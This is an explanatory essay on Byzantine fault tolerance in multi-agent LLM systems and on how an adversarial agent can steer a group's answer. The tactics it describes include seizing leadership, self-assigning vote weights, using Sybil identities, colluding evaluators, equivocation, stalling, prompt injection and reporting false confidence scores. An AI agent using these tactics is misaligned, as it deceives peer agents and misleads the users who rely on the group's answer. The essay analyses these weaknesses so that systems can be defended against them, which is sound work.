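# Why leader-based coordination and self-reported confidence are vulnerable to adversarial manipulation in multi-agent LLM systems

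## How a group of LLM agents settles on one answer, and what an adversarial member can do

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. An LLM agent is a running copy of such a model with its own instructions and often with tools, such as web search. It exchanges messages with other agents. Developers put several agents on one task because models have different strengths and because several attempts can expose a mistake that a single attempt would miss. The user still needs one answer, so the group needs a rule for settling on one. Many of these rules rely on a leader, an agent whose proposal the others vote on or whose instructions they follow. Others rely on self-reported confidence, a number or phrase in which an agent states how likely its own answer is to be right. An adversarial agent, one that deliberately departs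 from the agreed procedure to change the group's answer, can exploit both kinds of rule.

In this example, seven agents, numbered 1 to 7, work on a math problem whose correct answer is 12. Agents 1 to 4 run a strong model and answer 12. Agents 5 and 6 run a weaker model, make the same mistake and answer 15. Agent 7 is adversarial, and its task is to make the group return 15. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses this mix of agents in most of its experiments. The problem and the answers are invented.

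### From seven answers to one

In a majority vote, each agent answers alone and the group returns the most frequent answer. Here 12 wins by four votes to three. Agent 7 can influence the result only through its own vote, since no other agent reads its work. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that if each agent is even slightly more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one, a large enough group of independent agents will almost surely get it right. With four possible answers and a lead of 20 percentage points for the correct one, however, their general guarantee starts only above 100 agents (they add a separate result for small groups). Independence is also hard to achieve. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, warn that when agents share a model, prompt or source, their agreement can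 add little evidence.

In a debate, each agent answers alone, then spends a few rounds reading its peers' answers and revising its own. The group usually still takes a majority vote at the end. Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks to separate the effect of debate from that of voting, and found that most of the gain came from the vote. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for two rounds of debate and 76.9% for a vote without debate.

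Their explanation is a simple model of belief. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, adds one to the matching count whenever it reads an answer, and picks its own answer at random in proportion to its counts. Under these assumptions, the expected share of belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round (a martingale), so discussion does not move the group toward the correct answer on average. This holds only if every agent answers from its beliefs. Suppose six honest agents each start with six counts for 12, the correct answer, and four for 15, and each reads all seven answers, including its own. If the seventh agent is honest and starts with the same counts, the expected belief in 12 stays at 60%. If it always answers 15, the honest agents' expected belief in 12 drops to about 56% after one round and keeps falling. In this model, the liar therefore makes the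 other agents more likely to vote for 15, in addition to casting its own vote.

In other systems, the agents vote on a single answer. A leader proposes it, the rest accept or reject it, and it passes if it gets a quorum, the number of votes required for acceptance. With seven votes, a quorum is four under a majority rule and five under a two-thirds rule. If the vote fails, the procedure starts again with a new leader, as in the two blockchain-based systems that *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) aims to replace.

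An orchestrator can settle on an answer without a vote. It divides the task among other agents, collects their results and decides what to do with them (an agent that only divides the task is a planner). Anthropic describes its Research product as having a lead agent that coordinates the work and delegates to subagents running in parallel. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) tests a similar role, a judge, which reads the proposed solutions and picks one. If agent 7 were the orchestrator or the judge, it would receive the four correct answers and might discard them.

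The last method weights each agent's vote by its stated confidence. In ReConcile, a system by Chen and colleagues that Kaesberg describes, each agent gives an answer and a confidence score, and the answer with the highest combined confidence wins the round. The agents repeat this until they all give the same answer.

### Why designers want leaders and confidence scores

A leader saves a team of agents work, and having a single point of decision makes the system easier to build and quicker to finish. In *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2024), agents without a leader often sent redundant messages and got in one another's way. Teams with an appointed leader finished sooner and communicated only slightly more, in some cases less. The leader still has to delegate carefully. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* relays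 Anthropic's warning that agents without detailed task descriptions can "duplicate work, leave gaps, or fail to find necessary information".

These benefits come from dividing labor, and they don't necessarily carry over to choosing the right answer. Choi and colleagues also tested a centralized debate, in which one agent reads the others' answers and writes the updated response. After two rounds, its average accuracy was 65.5% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 72.1% for a single agent working alone, and 60.9% with Llama3.1-8B, compared with 62.0%. No agent in these tests was adversarial. Both models are small by current standards, and a stronger central agent may well do better, but the result is a reason to doubt that centralizing a decision improves it.

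Confidence scores can help when the majority is wrong. Suppose only agents 1 and 2 had found the correct answer, 12, and the other five had answered 15. A plain vote returns 15. If agents 1 and 2 report high confidence and the other five report low confidence, a rule that takes confidence into account can still return 12. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea to the extreme case, with a scheme meant to let one reliable agent outweigh six unreliable ones.

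All of this depends on calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated agent that states a confidence of 0.9 should be right nine times in ten. Chen and colleagues compared a plain vote, a vote weighted by raw confidence and a vote weighted by calibrated confidence. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), the calibrated version did only slightly better than the other two, and it still relies on each agent's report of its own confidence.

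### The Byzantine generals problem

Computer scientists studied the problem of untrustworthy group members long before LLMs. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) imagines generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, but some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible, because a lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from the other lieutenant that the commander ordered a retreat, cannot tell which of the two is lying. It is also impossible in larger groups if a third of the generals are traitors. If a procedure worked for such a group, three generals could each simulate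 a third of it and thereby solve the three-general case, which has already been ruled out. This gives the classical bound that n agents can tolerate f Byzantine ones (agents that may send wrong or inconsistent messages) only if n is at least 3f + 1, so seven agents can tolerate at most two.

For this bound, Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that everyone notices when a message fails to arrive. They also let a traitor put anything in a message, including a false report of what somebody else said. Unforgeable signatures prevent such false reports, and lieutenants can expose a commander who signs two different orders by comparing them. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) reports that with signatures and a known limit on message delay, a group can relay one sender's value consistently for any f below n, and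 can agree on a common value if f is below n/2. The standard protocols for networks with no such limit again require n to be at least 3f + 1. All these results depend on someone knowing n. Yang and colleagues point out that in open systems agents can join, or create further agents, while the system runs, so the adversarial share of the group may change.

A more basic problem for LLM agents is that the bound concerns agreement, and a group can agree on a wrong answer. When the commander is a traitor, the loyal lieutenants satisfy the requirement by all following the same bad order. Lamport and colleagues note that in real computers, a solution guarantees that all processors use the same input value, but not that the value is meaningful. To guard against bad plans, they suggest a majority vote among the generals. They reason that a few traitors can tip such a vote only if the loyal generals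 are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan can be called bad.

That reasoning works for choosing between attack and retreat, but not for a question with one correct answer. If agent 4 also makes a mistake, the honest agents split three to three and agent 7 decides the vote, but 15 is still wrong. Voting among replicated computers also relies on every working machine giving the same output for the same input. Honest LLM agents don't meet this condition, because a model samples its output and can answer the same question differently twice.

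### Faulty agents and adversarial agents

Lee and colleagues adapt the old vocabulary to LLMs by calling an agent Byzantine if in some round it departs from ideal behavior and sends its neighbors unreliable information. Byzantine agents can be faulty or adversarial. A faulty agent follows the protocol but gives wrong or noisy answers because it is weak, uncertain or mistaken. An adversarial agent does not follow the protocol and may do anything. They call every agent that is not adversarial "honest", so faulty agents such as 5 and 6 are both honest and Byzantine. The other agents cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether its sender is faulty or adversarial. A faulty agent may recover in a later round if a better answer from a neighbor corrects it.

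Zheng and colleagues report that their scheme holds up with six Byzantine agents out of seven, a fault rate of 85.7%, whereas the classical bound allows only two. Their Byzantine agents were weaker models. They paired GPT-4o-mini with GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, and chose ten questions per task that the stronger model answers well and the weaker one badly. Lee and colleagues object that the scheme assumes a Byzantine agent reports its confidence honestly. The result is therefore evidence that one competent agent can outweigh six honest but weak ones, but very little evidence that the scheme can withstand even one that lies. "Byzantine" is similarly ambiguous in the running example, where three agents meet Lee and colleagues' definition, one more than the classical bound allows, but only one lies.

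### How an agent becomes adversarial, and what it can do

In the simplest case, an outsider runs the adversarial agent. Jo and Park consider open networks, such as markets for computing power on public blockchains, where strangers supply some of the agents and nobody vets them. An attacker can also alter the instructions of an agent that used to be trustworthy. With prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need access to the agent, and instead plants text in a web page or document that the agent will read and treat as an instruction. Yang and colleagues classify attackers by their position: outside the system with control over content, at the user's interface, in control of one or more members, or in control of shared parts such as the coordinator or the message router.

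Poisoned input is hard to classify under these definitions. An agent that reads a false figure in a planted document and passes it on in good faith has followed the protocol, so it counts as faulty rather than adversarial, even though an attacker chose the error. The confidence it reports may also be sincere.

Once an agent is adversarial, it has more options than giving a bad answer. Jo and Park's threat model covers most of them, and Lee and colleagues add the falsified confidence score:

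- It can answer wrongly. Jo and Park simulated this by inserting advertisements into answers and changing numbers at random.
- It can send different messages to different peers. Agent 7 might send 12 to agents 1 to 3 and 15 to agents 4 to 6, so that the honest agents no longer work from the same information. This is the generals' traitor exactly, and signatures help to expose it.
- It can stay silent. Under a two-thirds rule three silent agents out of seven block every decision, and a silent leader can hold up a round by itself. Because LLM calls are slow, each repeated round is expensive.
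- It can collude. Several adversaries can back the same wrong answer or, where agents grade one another, give full marks to their allies and zero to everyone else. Yang and colleagues add that compromised agents can coordinate through messages that look entirely ordinary.
- It can misstate its confidence. Agent 7 writes 1.0 next to its 15.

A false confidence score has no counterpart in the Byzantine generals problem, where all votes have equal weight. It is also very easy to send and hard to detect. Recipients can compare contradictory messages and notice silence, but "15, confidence 1.0" is a well-formed message that a correct and confident agent could also send, and a signature proves only who sent it.

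An adversarial agent can also gain influence by becoming the leader. Agent 7 has one of seven votes as an ordinary member, but as leader it decides which answer the other six vote on, and as orchestrator it may decide the answer outright. If it reports a confidence score of 1.0, it can also count for more than an honest agent that reported some doubt. Lee and colleagues address this with receiver-side scoring, in which each agent judges the content of a message and ignores the sender's claim about it. Without such a check, an agent can gain influence through its position or its score before any other agent has worked out whether the answer is 12 or 15.

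## Theory and simulation: an adversarial leader in a voting protocol

Lee and colleagues claim that leader-based coordination is open to adversarial manipulation. How vulnerable it is depends on what the other agents check before they vote and how quickly they can replace a bad leader. LLM systems that pair a leader with a vote take much of their design from older protocols for replicated computers. The classic one is PBFT (Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance), which Castro and Liskov published in 1999. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) later greatly reduced the communication needed to replace a leader. In both protocols, clients send commands to a set of computers called replicas. The honest replicas must execute the same commands in the same order, even if f of the n = 3f + 1 replicas are Byzantine.

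### A round in PBFT and HotStuff

With seven replicas, the protocol tolerates f = 2 Byzantine replicas, and a quorum is n − f = 5 votes. A PBFT leader proposes the next command and the replicas vote on it. Five votes for the same proposal form a quorum certificate, which proves that no rival proposal can win the same round. Any two groups of five replicas share at least three members, and at most two of those are Byzantine, so a rival certificate would need an honest replica to vote for both proposals, which the protocol forbids. The replicas then vote a second time to commit the command. This protects the decision if the leader fails halfway, because the next leader can show the replicas that its own proposal is safe to vote for.

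A PBFT leader stays in place from one decision to the next. If it stalls, the replicas start a new view, which is a numbered term with one leader. The new leader collects reports from five replicas about the latest certificate each has seen, and relays them to justify its proposal. Yin and colleagues call this procedure "far from simple" and prone to bugs, and the amount of communication it requires grows with the cube of n.

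HotStuff adds a third vote, which spares the new leader this justification, and it routes every message through the leader. One view runs as follows:

1. Each replica sends the new leader the most recent certificate it holds. The leader waits for five of these messages and builds its proposal on the newest certificate among them.
2. In the prepare phase, the leader sends its proposal to every replica. Each replica checks that the proposal fits the history it has already accepted and returns a signed vote. The leader combines five votes into a certificate.
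3. In the pre-commit phase, the leader sends out this certificate and the replicas vote again, which gives a second certificate.
4. In the commit phase, the leader sends out the second certificate. A replica that receives it locks onto the proposal, meaning that it will reject a conflicting one unless the leader can show a more recent certificate. It then votes a third time.
5. In the decide phase, the leader sends out a certificate of the third vote and the replicas execute the command.

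If a replica's timer runs out at any stage, the replica moves to the next view, doubles its timer and sends its latest certificate to the next leader.

A HotStuff leader has more chances to cause delay than a PBFT leader. *Analysis of LFT2* (2020) notes that the leader is crucial in PBFT only when it makes its proposal, but in HotStuff it is crucial in every phase, because each node sends its messages only to the leader. A HotStuff leader still can't fake a decision, because a certificate needs five signatures and the adversaries hold two.

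Yin and colleagues prove that two honest replicas never commit conflicting commands. They also prove that once the network delivers messages on time, an honest leader will bring about a decision if the honest replicas stay in its view long enough. Like the solutions to the generals' problem, these results guarantee that honest replicas agree, but not that what they agree on is true. If agent 7 leads and gets five votes for 15, HotStuff works as intended, and every honest agent returns 15.

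This gap does little harm in replicated computers, because clients issue the commands and the leader only puts them in order. A bad leader can delay or reorder them. In an LLM group, however, the leader writes the answer, so the voters have to judge its quality, and neither PBFT nor HotStuff tests whether they judge well.

### BlockAgents and Trusted MultiLLMN

BlockAgents, which Bei Chen and colleagues presented in 2024, divides its agents into workers, who propose answers, and evaluators, who judge them. According to Jo and Park, each evaluator tries to build a block containing its assessments and the corresponding rewards, and the first to broadcast a valid block becomes the leader. The other evaluators debate the block over several rounds. If a majority votes for it, it joins the blockchain, a shared record that makes tampering evident but also preserves any bad decision the evaluators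 made. If the leader fails to get a majority within a preset number of rounds, the process starts again with a new leader.

Trusted MultiLLMN, the system in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025), stays closer to HotStuff. In the prepare phase, the leader sends the user's question and its own answer to the other agents, the followers. Each follower writes its own answer and compares the two. It votes 0 if it thinks its own answer is better, and 1 otherwise. The votes carry weights that add up to 1, and the proposal passes if the weight behind it, including the leader's own, exceeds two thirds. In the commit phase, the leader sends the followers a proof of the vote, which they check and confirm. Once the confirmations also reach two thirds of the weight, the leader records the answer. If the system detects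 that a leader is malicious, it advises the user to ask an LLM on another device.

Jo and Park describe this leadership as rotating, but in Luo and colleagues' design the leader is whichever LLM the user contacts. The difference matters when a vote fails. Luo and colleagues put the chance of success within k attempts at 1 − (f/n)^k, which for n = 7 and f = 2 gives 71%, 92% and 98% for one, two and three attempts. This formula fits a system that draws a new leader at random each time. In the retry procedure they describe, which they intend for network delays, the same leader proposes again, so a user who has contacted agent 7 gets agent 7 on every attempt.

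In simulations, Luo and colleagues find that their protocol has higher "consensus security", measured as the probability that a proposal passes, than PBFT and two other protocols. When each follower has a 90% chance of approving, the other protocols succeed more than 98% of the time and theirs adds 1.2%. A wrong answer that passes counts as a success on this measure, so an adversarial leader who gets 15 accepted improves the score.

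Their formula for this probability also shows how unequal weights can help a weak proposal. Take ten agents, each with an even chance of approving the leader's answer. With equal weights, the proposal has about a 15% chance of reaching two thirds. If the weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance rises to about 27%, because a few heavy votes can now carry it. Luo and colleagues count such a rise as a gain in security. (When each agent's chance of approving is above two thirds, their formula gives the opposite result, and unequal weights make acceptance less likely.)

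Luo and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to rate answers. Satisfaction was 20.5% higher than with a single LLM and 8.8% higher than with a group that had no consensus protocol. This is some evidence that the system picks good answers in ordinary use, but they don't report how an adversarial leader affected the ratings.

### Letting the leader set the weights

In Trusted MultiLLMN, the weight agent i gives to agent j is αA + βB, where α + β = 1. A is agent j's share of the quality scores agent i has assigned, and B is its share of the trust scores. At the start of each round, the initiator may reset both according to how the others performed in the previous round. The initiator is also the leader, so the agent whose answer is being voted on can decide how much each vote counts.

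Suppose agent 7 leads and gives itself a score of 13 and every other agent a score of 1, for both quality and trust. It then holds 13/19 of the weight, or 68%, and its answer passes even if all six followers reject it. With one accomplice, it can use less extreme scores. If it gives itself and the accomplice a 6 each and the other five agents a 1 each, the pair holds 12/17 of the weight, or 71%.

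Followers could stop this by comparing the leader's weights with their own records, but Luo and colleagues describe no such check. Their followers verify a threshold signature, a single signature that the leader can assemble only from enough partial ones. HotStuff requires partial signatures from five of seven replicas. If Trusted MultiLLMN keeps that rule, agent 7 can't produce a valid proof alone, but the protection then comes from the number of signers rather than their weights. If signers holding two thirds of the weight are enough, agent 7 can produce a valid proof by itself.

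Honestly assigned weights can also break the protocol's guarantee. Luo and colleagues' safety proof in effect gives every agent the same weight, so that f Byzantine agents hold f/n of the total. In an earlier version of the paper, Luo and colleagues list the quality weights they calculated for ten real models, from 0.027 for SparkDesk to 0.206 for Qwen 2.5. If all ten vote with equal trust and quality counts for half of the weight, the three best-rated models hold 41% of the total. The proof tolerates three Byzantine agents out of ten only because it assumes they hold 30%. If the three best-rated models are Byzantine, they can block any decision. If the honest agents are also evenly split between two answers, the three models can vote for both and get both accepted.

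An attacker would need to compromise the best-rated models to do this, and the trust scores are supposed to identify models that misbehave. But Luo and colleagues don't address how to measure trust, and they draw the trust weights in their simulations from a normal distribution, so they don't test whether the system would detect an adversarial agent.

### How an attacker becomes the leader

An attacker can target any method of choosing a leader, and most methods become weaker if one attacker can register many identities.

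| How the group chooses a leader | How an attacker gets the position | What many fake identities add |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: one agent leads until it fails, as in PBFT | Compromise that agent once, then cause no delays | Votes for its proposals |
| Rotation: each agent takes a turn, as in HotStuff | Wait for a turn, or compromise the agents next in line | A larger share of the turns |
| Race: the first valid block wins, as in BlockAgents | Skip the evaluation and submit invented scores quickly | More entries in the race |
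| Vote: the agents elect a leader | Behave well until elected, or collude with other voters | More votes |
| Highest weight: the most trusted agent leads | Build up a good record first, or inflate a score | Accomplices who rate one another highly |
| User's choice: the agent that the user contacts leads, as in Trusted MultiLLMN | Offer users a fast or convenient service | More places for users to arrive |

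A fixed leader is the easiest target because the attacker needs to succeed only once. PBFT replaces a leader that stops making progress, but a leader that promptly proposes plausible wrong answers gives the others no reason to replace it.

An honest LLM evaluator has to read and score every answer before it can build a block, which requires slow and costly model calls. A dishonest one can finish sooner by making up the scores. Unless the validity check can distinguish careful assessments from invented ones, the race favors the evaluator that does the least work.

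How well rotating the leader protects a protocol depends largely on whether the attacker can predict the order. Yin and colleagues suggest a fixed mapping from view numbers to replicas, which everyone knows. *Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022), a review of these protocols, reports that LibraBFT, a variant of HotStuff, also takes replicas in turn. *A Performance Analysis of BFT Consensus for Blockchains* (2024) describes a version of HotStuff with a random leader in each view. A random draw prevents the attacker from targeting the next leader in advance, provided that nobody can predict or influence the draw. It doesn't help against fake identities, because an attacker with half the identities still leads half the time.

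Security researchers call the use of many fake identities a Sybil attack. Agent 7 alone is one adversary among seven agents, which is within the classical bound. If it registers two more identities, it controls three of nine agents. A group of nine can tolerate only two adversaries, so the protocol's guarantees no longer hold, even though the other six agents are still honest.

Byrenheid, Strufe and Roos (2020), in *Attack resistant Leader Election in Social Overlay Networks by Leveraging Local Voting*, found that existing Byzantine leader elections all assume that Byzantine nodes are a minority, so they fail when an attacker can create identities freely. They designed an alternative for networks in which each link represents a real-world trust relationship. Every node starts by naming itself as leader. In each round, it checks the choices of three random neighbors and adopts any name that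 at least two of them share. If all three differ, it adopts one of them at random. Honest nodes consult only their neighbors, so a thousand fake nodes behind a single link have no more influence than one fake node would.

In their simulations on a real social network, an attacker with at most twice as many links as the average honest node had a 1.9% chance of becoming leader. The election is less complete than a classical one. More than 80% of nodes quickly agreed in networks where a few nodes have very many links, but agreement was much slower where links were evenly spread. The election's protection also comes from the difficulty of persuading real people to accept a connection. An open market for agents has no such obstacle unless its operator creates one, for instance by vetting members or charging for each identity.

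### How much delay an adversarial leader causes

Suppose a group tries its agents as leaders in random order, without repeats, until it reaches an honest one, and each adversarial leader wastes one round. An adversary wastes a round only if it comes before all n − f honest agents, which happens with probability 1/(n − f + 1). With f adversaries, the expected number of wasted rounds is f/(n − f + 1). For n = 7 and f = 2, that is a third of a round.

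An attacker who knows the leader order and can choose which agents to compromise will take the first two in line. This wastes f = 2 rounds, six times the average for a random order. HotStuff's timers widen the gap because they double after each failure. If the first timeout lasts T, the two bad leaders cause a delay of T + 2T = 3T, while the average delay for a random order is about 0.4T. A system that gives each leader three rounds to win a majority, as Jo and Park assume for BlockAgents, loses up to six rounds to the same two agents.

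Protocol designers already know the worst case, in which f leaders fail in a row. Yin and colleagues count the signatures sent over the network in this case, and one of HotStuff's main advantages is that this number grows much more slowly than in PBFT. But when every round includes slow LLM calls, the same two failures can also delay the protocol by minutes.

### How bad an accepted answer can be

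If an adversarial leader wants the group to return a particular answer, it needs a proposal just good enough to pass, and causing delay is a poor use of its position.

Under the voting rule in Trusted MultiLLMN, honest agents accept any proposal at least as good as their own answer. An adversarial leader with f colluding votes, including its own, needs q − f honest votes to reach a quorum of q. If honest agents judge quality accurately, the leader's answer only has to match the (q − f)-th worst honest answer. With n = 7 and f = 2, there are five honest answers. The leader has to match the second worst of them under a majority quorum of q = 4, and the median under a two-thirds quorum of q = 5.

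Suppose the attacker in the running example also compromises agent 4. The honest agents are now 1, 2 and 3, who answer 12, and 5 and 6, who answer 15. Agent 7 proposes 15. Agents 5 and 6 accept it because it matches their own answer, and the two adversarial votes bring the total to four, so a majority rule returns 15. Under a two-thirds rule, the proposal fails because it needs a fifth vote, which would have to come from an agent who answered 12.

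A higher quorum also makes it harder for an honest leader's answer to pass, because the adversaries can vote against every honest leader. With q = 5, an honest leader needs all five honest votes, so its answer must match the best honest answer. With q = 4, it must match at least the second best. An honest leader therefore needs a better answer than an adversarial leader does to reach the same quorum.

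If no two honest answers are equally good, only three of the seven agents can get a proposal through under a two-thirds quorum: the honest agent with the best answer and the two adversaries, provided the adversaries' answer is as good as the honest median. If leaders come up in random order, the first proposal to pass is adversarial two times out of three, even though adversaries make up only 29% of the group. Under a majority rule, two honest agents can succeed, so the adversaries win half the time, and their answer doesn't have to be as good.

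Ties help the honest agents, because when a question has one correct answer, the agents who found it are equally good and will accept one another's proposals, as agents 1, 2 and 3 would. The problem is worse for essays, plans or code, where almost every agent can find some reason to prefer its own version.

### DecentLLMs: replacing the leader with evaluators

Jo and Park's own proposal, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Worker agents answer the question in parallel without communicating and send their answers to a separate group of evaluators. A reliable broadcast protocol prevents a worker from sending different answers to different evaluators. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on how well it avoids each of five faults: contradicting known facts, inventing facts, departing from the instructions, departing from the context, and using faulty logic.

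The evaluators exchange their scores, and each one combines them with a geometric median. Each evaluator's five scores for an answer form a point in five-dimensional space, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' points. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

A geometric median resists extreme scores because each point pulls on the result equally, however far away it is. Jo and Park give an example with eight honest evaluators and one adversarial one. The honest evaluators gave the best answer between 66 and 100 points out of 100, with an average of 88.8, and the adversary gave it 0. The average of all nine scores was 78.9, but the geometric median was 88.2, close to the honest evaluators' average.

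Jo and Park compared DecentLLMs with leader-based voting on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. DecentLLMs answered 71% correctly, while leader-based voting answered 64% correctly with a two-thirds quorum and 50% with a majority quorum. These results fit the quality calculation, in which a lower quorum lets worse answers through.

However, Jo and Park simulated the two baselines by assuming that the leader's answer ranked just high enough to pass, rather than by electing leaders and counting votes. With nine workers, that means fourth best for the two-thirds rule and fifth best for the majority rule. If leaders came from anywhere among those able to pass, their answers would usually rank higher, and the baselines would probably do better. But the assumed ranks also leave out colluding votes, which would let even worse answers through. The 64% and 50% therefore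 apply to one assumed rank under each rule, and are weak evidence of how a real leader-based system would perform. With only 100 questions, the seven-point gap could also be due to chance, though the 21-point gap is less likely to be.

The gap in capability between the models further complicates the comparison. The workers ran open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, while the evaluators included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which were far more capable and could have answered the questions themselves. Jo and Park also leave out the plain majority vote, which Choi and colleagues found hard to beat.

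Jo and Park report that DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision regardless of the number of adversarial agents, while the time for the two leader-based designs, BlockAgents and Trusted MultiLLMN, rose almost linearly with that number. This is again a simulation. It reproduced the communication patterns of the leader-based designs and assumed the worst case, in which an attacker knows the leader order and wastes f rounds by having the adversaries lead one after another from the start. If the order were random, seven agents with two adversaries would lose a third of a round on average, and a leaderless design would have much less to gain. The comparison also predates AgentChain, a 2026 system listed by Yang and colleagues that shares some authors with BlockAgents.

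Silent adversarial workers can also delay DecentLLMs, an effect that doesn't show up when the number of bad leaders is increased. Because workers run at different speeds, Jo and Park recommend a generous time limit for answers. A silent worker can make the evaluators wait until that limit expires on every question.

### What the leaderless design still needs

DecentLLMs needs honest evaluators that can recognize a good answer, but Jo and Park's example shows how unreliable their scores can be. One correct answer received 19 points from o4-mini and 100 from Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o gave 94 points to a wrong answer that Qwen3-235B scored at 17. A different wrong answer finished fourth out of ten with a combined score of 83.0, ahead of two correct ones. The system still chose a correct answer, but Jo and Park acknowledge that the scoring needs to improve.

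An adversary could exploit this noise in a way that the experiments did not test. The advertisements and altered numbers in the adversarial answers were easy to spot, and Jo and Park note that this kept the scores low. The adversarial answer in the example scored 28.5. A careful adversary would submit something like the wrong answer that scored 83.0, 5.2 points behind the winner. It would then need much less help from dishonest evaluators to win.

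The method also needs an honest majority of evaluators, and in practice a slim majority may not be enough. Jo and Park started with eight honest evaluators and added adversarial ones that colluded with the adversarial worker. The system still chose a correct answer with up to six adversarial evaluators, although with three or more, some honest workers ranked below the adversarial one. With seven, it chose the adversarial answer, even though eight of the fifteen evaluators were honest.

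A minority of colluders can determine the median when the honest evaluators disagree. Seven colluders who give identical scores pull the median toward a single point with a combined force of seven. Eight honest evaluators pull with a combined force of eight only if their scores all lie in exactly the same direction from that point. The more they disagree, the more their pulls cancel out, and once their combined force drops to seven or less, the median lands on the colluders' score. Jo and Park suggest letting the evaluators debate to reduce their disagreement, but a debate would also let the adversarial evaluators try to persuade the others.

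Removing the leader doesn't solve the problem of fake identities either, because DecentLLMs assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest. In an open network, an attacker who registers eight evaluators alongside seven honest ones can decide which answer gets the highest score without becoming leader.

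## Theory: how a false confidence score moves a weighted vote

A group can do without both a leader and evaluators if each agent grades its own answer. Every agent sends an answer with a confidence score from 0 to 1, and a formula called the aggregation rule combines these into one group answer. How much an agent gains by reporting 1.0 for a wrong answer depends heavily on how much weight the rule gives each score.

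We can compare the formulas on a case that is easy for the honest agents. Agents 1 to 6 all give the correct answer, 12, and each honestly reports a confidence of 0.80. Agent 7 answers 15 and reports a confidence of 1.0.

### Five rules for counting confidence

Write cᵢ for the confidence that agent i reports. The sum rule adds up the confidence behind each answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

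score(a) = Σ cᵢ, over all agents i that answered a

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to 16 outputs from one model, using either a score from 0 to 10 or a phrase ("Very confident" counts 3, "Moderately confident" 2 and "Uncertain" 1). *Compare to Correct* (2026) generalizes the rule by letting a filter first discard low-confidence answers. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) replaces cᵢ with exp(cᵢ/T) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. A small T magnifies differences in confidence, and a very large T gives a plain majority vote. All three papers sample a single model repeatedly, so no participant has a reason to misreport its confidence, but the arithmetic is the same for separate agents.

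A simpler rule returns the answer of whichever agent reports the highest confidence:

score(a) = max cᵢ, over all agents i that answered a

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) uses it when the two agents in a system disagree. This is sensible with only two agents, because there is no majority to overrule.

The mean rule divides the sum by the number of supporters, n(a):

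score(a) = (1/n(a)) Σ cᵢ, over all agents i that answered a

CP-WBFT picks its final answer this way and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. Zheng and colleagues, who proposed the scheme, reported that it succeeded with six weak agents out of seven.

Log-odds weights come from probability theory. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and an agent is right 80% of the time. It is then four times as likely to answer 12 when 12 is correct as when 15 is correct, so its vote multiplies the odds in favor of 12 by 4. If the agents err independently, their factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights:

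wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is agent i's accuracy

*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing that these weights are optimal for two outcomes, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same formula for combining LLMs. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to K possible answers, where the weight becomes ln((K − 1)pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), and proves that no other rule using the same information is right more often.

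These proofs assume that the designer knows pᵢ, the agent's true accuracy. Some systems replace pᵢ with a confidence score for each individual answer. For each report with confidence C, *CGES* (2025) multiplies the score of the reported answer by C and the score of every other answer by (1 − C)/(K − 1), which is the log-odds rule in another form. Elahi and colleagues also test a vote that sums the log-odds of confidence, with a learned weight for each source. One of the two kinds of confidence they use is self-reported.

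The stepped rule belongs to ReConcile, the discussion system that Chen, Saha and Bansal (2024), in *ReConcile*, built from three different models. LLMs tend to report high confidence whether they are right or wrong, so raw scores barely separate good answers from bad ones. ReConcile spreads the scores out before adding them:

| Reported confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 or more, below 1.0 | 0.8 |
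| 0.8 or more, below 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6, below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

### What agent 7 has to report

| Rule | Score of 12 | Score of 15 | Report that makes 15 win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.8 | 1.0 | None |
| Highest confidence | 0.80 | 1.0 | Anything above 0.80 |
| Highest mean | 0.80 | 1.0 | Anything above 0.80 |
| Log-odds, two possible answers | 8.3 | Infinite | Anything above 0.99976 |
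| ReConcile's steps | 3.0 | 1.0 | None |

A single adversary can defeat the maximum and mean rules, and adding honest agents doesn't help, because one agent reporting 0.81 would still beat six hundred reporting 0.80. In tests without an adversary, Chen and colleagues found that the maximum rule scored 74.7% on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, compared with 77.1% for a plain majority vote, though that gap is not much larger than the variation between runs.

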